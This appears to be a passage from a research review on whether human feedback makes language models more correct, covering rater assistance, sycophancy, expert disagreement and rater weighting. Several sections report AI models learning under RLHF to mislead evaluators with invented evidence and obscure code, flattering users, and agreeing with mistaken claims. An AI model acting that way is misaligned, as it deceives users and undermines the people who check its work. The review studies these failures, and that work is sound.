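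The rubrics may have measured something else. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels earned the same points. A rubric might give a point for naming the correct filing form, which an intermediate answer can do as well as an excellent one. The low correlation is therefore evidence against using these rubrics to detect differences in depth and nuance, but weaker evidence about whether they catch legal mistakes. Unlike a choice made without explanation, a rubric score also shows the developer where an answer fell short.

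Yang and colleagues didn't train any reward models, so we don't know which labels would have worked better in training. But their result fits the Skywork experiment, where notes on what to look for added much less than the full protocol, which included a means of checking.

### Physicians who took an AI model's advice

AI tools help raters only if raters can tell good advice from bad. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, the physicians saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

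The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come simply from looking at the question again. Someone who favours considered judgments would still count that as a gain, and it would be easier to obtain.

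The physicians' response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported it.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept her answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

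The citations may have made physicians less able to resist wrong advice, but the study can't establish this because the researchers didn't vary the citations. The physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and someone who already found that answer persuasive may have been more inclined to think the citations supported it. The 35% figure also comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations, which would show whether citations have this effect.

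### Whose judgment an assisted label records

The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians it assisted. The physicians would have reached 94% if they had accepted CORA's advice whenever it was right and kept their own correct answers whenever it was wrong. So they had knowledge that CORA lacked, but they lost the benefit of that knowledge by rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice.

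A developer that collected labels this way would pay for physicians and get answers slightly worse than the AI's own. The Skywork result is more encouraging. Curation by language models alone raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, so Skywork's raters apparently added something those models could not. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judges may have been too weak, and that they could not afford to use the latest reasoning models at that scale.

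Assistance can also turn scattered mistakes into a shared bias. Suppose 70% of raters would get a question right by themselves, but the same assistant shows all of them a wrong answer with a convincing citation. If only 35% of those who were right keep their answer, as in the dermatology study, about 24% of the final labels are correct. The majority is now wrong, when it would have been right without help, and the raters agree with each other more than before. This can happen on some questions even if the assistant raises average accuracy.

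How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the rater. If a label serves as evidence about a fact, in Coyne's sense, the developer can use whichever combination of person and machine is most often right. But if a representative panel has authority over contested questions, an assistant that tells its members what a good answer looks like shifts some of that authority to the company that built it. Even Skywork's notes do this to a degree, since a language model wrote the list of desirable qualities. Liu and colleagues concede that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

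Developers can track the assistant's influence by recording each rater's choice before and after she sees its advice, as Chanda and colleagues did. When many raters switch to the same answer, someone who has not seen the advice can check the sources. This check costs more than a single label, but it is only needed for pairs where the assistant changed the result.

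## Does training on approval make answers more correct?

A rater who chooses between two answers judges their facts, tone, length and layout all at once. If she gives the facts enough weight, training on her choices should make answers more accurate, even though nobody asked her about accuracy.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured that weight with two groups of paid raters. The first group scored summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. The second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, stating something false, or misreporting the material in the request. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

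Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misreported material lowered it too, but much less. (Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were so rare in these texts that this means little.)

A second experiment suggests that raters missed many of the false statements, rather than noticing them and not minding. Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed chat models to sound either authoritative or unsure of themselves, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Paid raters found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more false statements in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

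Assertiveness correlated with overall scores (0.68). This doesn't show that raters reward confidence for its own sake, since better answers may also sound more confident. The researchers suspect that RLHF makes models more assertive, because Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. But the two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

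### How much raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the features that raters reward, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then predicted the raters' choices from those features and were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

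Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of an answer being chosen. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Other things being equal, no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

With a weak drift penalty, training magnifies a six-point bias toward agreement. If 56% of raters prefer the agreeing answer and both answers start out equally common, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the agreeing answer about 92% of the time.

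But agreeing with the user isn't a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They did this for Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by raters in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less.

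| User's claim | Anthropic, 2022 | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human labels don't simply teach models to flatter, because the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The Anthropic column fits this conclusion fairly well, but the Arena column doesn't, because voters there favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

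The researchers also point out that a reward model could learn the wrong lesson from a dataset full of valid claims. Raters may have good reasons to prefer answers that agree with those claims, but the model may learn only to favor agreement. The researchers didn't train any reward models on these labels, so they couldn't test whether this happens.

### Approval and correctness before and after RLHF

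To learn what training does, researchers have to train a model and compare how often people think it is right with how often it is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. People who had read the passage without a time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

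Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models in three set-ups. Two used a reading task, with one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. The third used a programming task. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

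People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

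| Set-up | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judgments of the task | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval here is the share of answers that evaluators thought correct. It rose in every set-up, while actual correctness barely changed. In the second set-up, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

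Before training, the reading model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included invented statistics, which an evaluator gave as the reason for believing it. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. One program passed all three tests its evaluator wrote, but only about a third of the benchmark's tests.

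### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no support for the original claims. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic.

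According to the original paper's list of training data, the reading model received the question and the two options during RLHF, but not the passage. This is a weakness because the reward model, which received the same information plus the argument, couldn't check the argument against the passage. It could still learn what a persuasive argument looks like. The evaluators did have the passage, as raters for a real product usually would.

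The programming result has a different limitation because no human labels went into the reward. The two-test rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. So the rule approximated a hurried programmer's judgment fairly well, but a model trained on real verdicts might have learned something else.

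Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. This suggests that their training method could improve answers when correctness was rewarded, but it doesn't address the objection that the other rewards were unrealistic.

The corrected rerun covered only one experiment, so it doesn't refute the other two. But it does mean we can't treat the 24-point rise in accepted errors as a typical effect of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't question the broader claim that training on human feedback rewards a model for misleading people.

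*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence for that claim. It compared a model before and after RLHF on the Marketplace benchmark. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. The model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. These are faults of wording, so the result doesn't show whether fewer answers were correct.

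More recent models differ widely in how readily they give in to a mistaken user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The developers don't publish how much each model learned from approval, so the test can't explain the differences, but it does show that current training doesn't inevitably produce this kind of sycophancy.

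### Why more training can reverse the effect

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a trait more common. They start from the optimal policy described earlier, which reweights the starting model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. Write $t$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $t$ means stronger optimization. If $g$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, the share of answers with the trait changes by

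$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{t r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t r}\right]} \;\approx\; t\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) \quad\text{for small } t$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers to the question. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it. Under light optimization, then, a trait spreads if its owners have the higher average score, whatever earned them that score. Wrong answers can spread even though the reward model gives credit for being right.

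Suppose that a model answers a question correctly half the time, but is usually plain when right and confident when wrong. Of its answers, 40% are correct and plain, 10% correct and confident, 10% wrong and plain, and 40% wrong and confident. The reward is 0.5 for correctness plus 1 for confidence. Correct answers then score 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.8. The covariance between correctness and reward is

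$$0.5 \times 0.25 \;+\; 1 \times (0.10 - 0.25) = -0.025$$

The first term is the direct gain from rewarding correctness. The second is the loss that arises because only 10% of answers are both correct and confident, compared with the 25% expected if the two traits were unrelated. Correctness should therefore fall at first, by about 2.5 points for each unit of $t$. The exact shares are as follows.

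| Strength of optimization | Correct and confident | Wrong and confident | All confident | All correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $t = 0$ (starting model) | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| $t = 1$ | 19.5% | 47.4% | 66.9% | 48.3% |
| $t = 3$ | 47.6% | 42.4% | 90.0% | 57.0% |

At $t = 1$, training has mostly replaced plain answers with confident ones, and most of the confident ones were wrong. But answers that are both correct and confident have the highest reward, 1.5, so their share grows fastest. Because they start at only 10%, correctness doesn't return to 50% until about $t = 1.9$, after which it keeps rising.

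The recovery depends on the model sometimes giving answers that are both correct and confident. If the 10% were correct and plain instead, the highest-scoring answers would be confident and wrong, and only about 22% of answers would be correct at $t = 3$. Strong optimization can also do harm when correct answers score higher on average but a few wrong ones have extremely high scores. Light training would then make answers more correct, but harder training would eventually favour those few wrong answers.

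The calculation assumes a reward that stays the same however far training moves the model. The experiments on over-optimization showed that a real reward model becomes less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so the calculation is not a reason to train harder.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several answers from a chat model and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. So the same reward model can make a chat model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on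 a large minority.

### Advice that people rate highly

These examples have answer keys, but many people ask chat models about quarrels with friends or partners, where no key shows who is right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people respond when the model takes their side. A version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2026.

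The researchers first tested 11 chat models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said in 51% of cases that the poster was not at fault.

They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a response that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table shows how ratings on seven-point scales differed between sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses.

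| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Its responses mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

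The experiments measured what people said they would do and did not track whether they apologised. The researchers also heard only one side of each story in the second experiment, so they could not tell how many participants had been in the wrong. But they assigned participants to the two models at random, so both groups should have had about equally good cases. The model's attitude changed participants' opinions of themselves regardless of whether they had been in the right.

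Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, and we can't tell from a 9% difference in average ratings how often the flattering response would win a side-by-side comparison. But in both experiments, a developer that rewarded the higher rating would favour advice that left people surer of themselves and less willing to reconcile. Asking for the rating later might not help much, because someone who loses a friend after following the advice may well blame the friend.

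### When approval and correctness rise together

Approval is a better guide to correctness when the correct answer is also the more satisfying one. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared a sycophantic answer, which convincingly agreed with the mistaken user, with two truthful ones. One only corrected the mistake, and the other also explained it. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

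People who compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections also tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and weren't the users who held the mistaken belief. The test was demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

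The same reward model could make even a deliberately sycophantic chat model more truthful. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers from such a model for each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. If they had always chosen a truthful answer where one existed, about 25% would have been. Training on approval can therefore make answers more correct, but by much less than is possible.

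The starting model matters as much as the raters. If right and wrong answers in the worked example were equally likely to be confident, and the reward stayed the same, correctness would rise to 62% at $t = 1$ and 82% at $t = 3$, even though raters cared twice as much about confidence as about correctness. Developers can therefore train on approval more safely if they first teach the model to sound sure only when it is probably right.

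Having someone other than the user label the answers may help too. Like Schulman, Shapira and colleagues suspect that users who judge answers to their own questions encourage sycophancy, though they didn't test it.

Replacing human raters with a language model may not prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with another language model as the judge. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% under rubrics that emphasised such values and 36.9% under rubrics that favoured their opposites. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, so the 3-point difference is weak evidence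 of how often developers encourage it by accident.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a mistaken user. The penalty would be just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing during training. To apply it, the developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement and would need to know when the user is mistaken.

For questions with known answers, a developer can test a reward model before training with it. The developer can sample answers from the starting model, score them with the reward model, and compare the average scores of the right and wrong ones. If the wrong ones score higher, even light training will make them more common. The developer can't run this test on advice about a quarrel until it has decided whose judgment counts as correct.

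## Do experts agree enough to define quality?

When a person tells a chat model that she wants to die, there is no known right answer to check its reply against, so a developer would probably ask psychiatrists to judge the possible replies. Their judgments can serve as a standard only if other psychiatrists would make similar ones.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). The researchers wrote prompts about conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each responded to 90 prompts. The psychiatrists scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight scales, without knowing which model had written each one. Each scale had detailed descriptions of its points, and the psychiatrists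 had first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other answers.

| Scale | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
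| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all the single-rater figures are below 0.40. With all the scales pooled, differences between the answers accounted for only about 27% of the variation in scores.

According to the abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. In the detailed results, the figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 differ from their mean by an average of 0.44 points, and scores of 3, 4 and 5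 by 0.67, so the psychiatrists typically differed by a point or two on both subjects.

### Different outlooks or different strictness

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that did no harm. Psychiatrist B worried about safe answers so cold that "the person closes the chat and doesn't try again". Psychiatrist C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. They gave average scores of 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

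These outlooks fit the scores for boundaries especially well. Psychiatrist C gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that more discussion would not resolve it, because experts could agree only by giving up a defensible clinical philosophy or merely conforming. They also point out that A scored above C in 52% of comparisons and below C in only 15%, a gap that random errors would not produce.

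But a consistent gap between raters can come from strictness as well as philosophy. Two examiners may rank essays identically while one marks each a grade lower. The version of the ICC in the table counts such a gap as disagreement, and the gap can lower alpha even more. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, their scores would always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set would differ only half the time. Alpha would then be about −1. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but a constant gap is enough to produce a negative alpha.

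Such a gap in strictness cancels out when raters choose between two answers, as they usually do for reward models. The psychiatrists never made such choices, so we don't know how often they would have picked different answers. The clinicians in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) did. Leaving out ties, a clinician's overall preference matched the majority of the other clinicians 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So experts can disagree often about this kind of advice even when differences in strictness don't affect the result.

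The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so nobody can separate the outlook from that person's habits. None of them scored an answer twice, so the amount of random error is unknown. The interviews took place after the scoring, and people can usually find a reason for a score they have already given. The paper is also inconsistent about what the harm scores mean. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats C's high scores for harm as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 meant safest, C was the least worried about harm, which doesn't fit the researchers' account of C.

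The psychiatrists also saw only one answer at a time, written for a fictional user. B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." So some of their disagreement may be about facts they weren't given, such as whether the user lives alone, or facts nobody knows, such as how many people a cold answer drives away. Experts can disagree about these facts even if they share the same values. However, a chat model often has no more information about its user than the psychiatrists had, so developers who collect labels on single answers will face the same problem.

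Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. It is good evidence that qualified people with brief training may not share a single standard, but weaker evidence that they never could. A guideline could settle C's dispute with A about reminders. The developer would decide whether answers must include a reminder, perhaps after hearing both psychiatrists, and C could apply the rule without agreeing with it. C's label would then be what Coyne calls extension, and clinical philosophy would have shaped the rule when the developer wrote it.

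### Where experts agree better

Physicians agree more about whether an answer is correct than about how difficult a question is. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), their average kappa for correctness ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, depending on which model had written the answers, while their alpha for difficulty was only 0.21. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), narrow rating items about specific behaviour gave more reproducible rankings than several broad ratings.

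Experts can disagree even on factual questions, though. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians used a six-point scale to score a tool that advises patients how urgently they need care. They gave identical scores for medical jargon 90% of the time, but for the accuracy of the diagnosis only 25% of the time, although 77.5% of their diagnosis scores were within one point of each other. A rater can see jargon on the page, but has to work out the diagnosis herself. Experts can also agree when a question has no factual answer. Trained readers of fiction reached a kappa of 0.67 on some comparisons.

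Five experts in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) agreed much better than the psychiatrists. The ICC for their averaged scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, which implies roughly 0.37 to 0.76 for a single rater. Part of the difference may come from what they were scoring. The experts' ICC was 0.90 for prescriptions by AI models but 0.67 for prescriptions by doctors, which may have been more alike. The ICC is lower when answers are more alike, even if raters disagree by the same amount. For example, if real differences between answers have a variance of 1.5 and disagreement adds 0.5, the ICC is 0.75, but it falls to 0.29 if the variance between answers is only 0.2. The psychiatrists' ICC may have been lower for the same reason, since most of the answers they scored seemed fairly good to them.

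Their agreement doesn't show that the prescriptions work, since experts with the same training may share a bias.

### What an average hides

Suppose one psychiatrist gives an answer a 1 because it keeps a suicidal user talking before it mentions a crisis line, and another gives it a 5 for the same reason. The average is 3, which neither of them gave. A dull answer that both consider mediocre also averages 3. A reward model trained on the averages learns to treat the two answers as equally good, although the first may be dangerous.

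An average can sometimes be a reasonable compromise. If both psychiatrists would give a 4 to an answer that mentions the crisis line early and keeps the user talking, training on averages would favour that answer, and both would probably accept it. But averaging doesn't always divide influence equally. Because C gave almost every answer a 2 for boundaries, adding C's scores lowers nearly all the averages by a similar amount and barely changes their order. A and B would decide which answer the reward model prefers in most pairs, and its preferences would not reflect C's objection.

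One alternative is to predict the whole distribution of scores. The model would then learn that half of experts give the first answer a 1 and half a 5, and the developer could refuse to reward any answer that a substantial minority considers dangerous. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to choices between two answers, where the target is the share of raters who prefer each one. If the true share is $p$, an estimate from $m$ independent raters has a standard error of

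$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If experts are evenly split between two answers, the standard error of the measured share preferring one is 29 percentage points with three raters and 5 with a hundred. Three psychiatrists can reveal a dispute, but they are too few to show how the profession divides. An even split could also mean either that experts find the answers nearly identical or that each side thinks the other's choice is harmful.

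Another option is to model each expert separately. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict each expert's exact scores. Without examples from the expert, it was right 2% to 34% of the time. After fine-tuning on a small number of the expert's scores, it was right 22% to 46% of the time.

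Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their criteria, then added these descriptions to a model by editing its stored knowledge. Compared with adding only the expert's professional background, adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case from 32% to 18%. The researchers suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that their descriptions, given after the scoring, were partly rationalizations. If so, we should also be careful about the psychiatrists' interviews. But the editing technique may be bad at turning rules into scores. For innovativeness, the edited models matched the expert only 4% of the time on average, which is worse than random guessing on any scale of up to ten points. The models' limits must therefore explain some of the failure.

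The third alternative is to choose a panel. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how different people would label an answer, and the developer chooses whose predicted labels count. A crisis service might choose a panel of psychiatrists who put immediate safety first. Jafari and colleagues consider this choice harder for a general chat model, because the next user may be in danger or may only want tips on coping with stress. They recommend that experts state their outlook before rating. If several experts share each outlook, this would also test the claim that outlooks explain the disagreement, because experts with the same outlook should agree with each other more than with the rest.

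### Estimating reliability without an answer key

 

Some raters are more careful or better informed than others, and the developer wants to trust them more. It can estimate which raters these are even without correct answers to check their ratings against.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this while training a model to sort texts into $K$ categories. They assume that rater $i$ gives a genuine judgment with probability $\beta_i$ and otherwise guesses at random. The probability that she chooses label $y$ for text $Q$ is then

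$$\beta_i\,P_\theta(y \mid Q) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

where $P_\theta(y \mid Q)$ is the model's own probability for that label. Training adjusts the model and every $\beta_i$ together to make the actual labels as probable as possible. A rater whose labels the model can't predict gets a low $\beta_i$, and her labels then have less effect on the model. Suppose there are three categories and a rater picks one to which the model gives a probability of 0.1. If her $\beta_i$ is 0.9, the label moves the model 73% as much as it would in ordinary training. If her $\beta_i$ is 0.1, it moves the model only 3% as much.

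Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on real labels from crowd workers for personal attacks, toxicity and the sentiment of film reviews. It was the most accurate method in all 12 comparisons, beating the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. The researchers had deliberately combined the most and least reliable workers, which left many errors for the method to correct. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally reliable, the method made almost no difference.

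Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce labels from a fixed list, and didn't train reward models. The method also has particular trouble with two-option labels, the usual kind in RLHF. On one two-option task, it estimated a $\beta_i$ of only 0.28 for a simulated rater who was right 90% of the time.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use preferences between answers to estimate the true preference for each pair and how often each rater is right. Like Cai and Li's filter for inattentive users, their method alternates between two estimates until they stop changing. It then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. They report better results than standard methods, though they too trained the chat model directly, without a reward model. The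 method assumes that every pair has one true preference, so if raters A and B usually agreed and C did not, it would tend to treat C's different outlook as unreliability.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose four lay raters and one expert each compare the answers in ten pairs about medicines. The lay raters all choose the wrong answer in the same four pairs, perhaps because it sounds more reassuring, and the expert is always right. The developer doesn't know the right answers, so it scores each rater by how often they agree with the majority.

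| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each lay rater | 10 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Expert | 6 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

The developer would trust the expert least. Repeating the calculation with the new weights worsens the problem, because the lay raters' shared mistakes then count for even more.

More sophisticated formulas don't remove the problem. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model multiply the score gap by a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each rater, which is negative for someone who consistently prefers the worse answer. As *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes, such models can't tell a solution from its mirror image, since

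$$\alpha_k\,(s_i - s_j) = (-\alpha_k)\,\big((-s_i) - (-s_j)\big)$$

Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. The developer therefore can't tell from the labels alone which side is right, and needs other information to decide.

In one of Ghiasvand and colleagues' simulations, that information probably came from the model itself. Two of the three raters were wrong 90% of the time on two-option questions, so a model that always chose the wrong answer would have matched about 63% of the labels. The largest model was 26% accurate after ordinary training on these labels and 76% accurate after training with REALM. It presumably already favoured the right answers, so it learned to treat the two bad raters as unreliable. If it had started with the lay raters' mistake about medicines, it would have learned to treat the expert as unreliable.

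The developer can avoid this problem by mixing in pairs whose answers pharmacists have already settled. The lay raters will be right on about 60% of these and the expert on nearly all. A standard weighting for independent raters uses the logarithm of the odds of being right. This gives each lay rater a weight of 0.41 and an expert who is right 99% of the time a weight of 4.6, so the expert outvotes all four lay raters combined. But the settled pairs must include the kind that lay raters get wrong. If 40% of pairs are of that kind, five settled pairs chosen at random will include none about 8% of the time.

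Other outside checks, such as running the code or looking up the drug interaction, work the same way. Checking raters' consistency is less useful here. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how consistent they are with themselves, which at least wouldn't penalize the expert for disagreeing with the majority. But the lay raters would make their shared mistake consistently too, so they would still outvote the expert four to one. None of these checks can show which psychiatrist has the right philosophy.

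### Where to spend an expert's time

Experts often give an easy case the same label that cheaper raters or a language model would. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore used disagreement between models to choose cases for experts. Two education researchers were developing a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting tutors' remarks into 29 kinds of teaching move. Six language models from different companies applied an early version to 6,595 remarks, and He, Zhou and colleagues picked out remarks on which the models disagreed.

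They then tried three ways of using the experts' time, and in each one a language model rewrote the codebook. To test each version, they had the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks and compared the results with labels the experts had agreed on.

| How the codebook was revised | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No revision | 0 | 53.4% |
| Model alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
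| Experts answer the model's questions about its rules | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain their labels | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts revise it themselves over six months | about 300, for the whole project | 57.8% |

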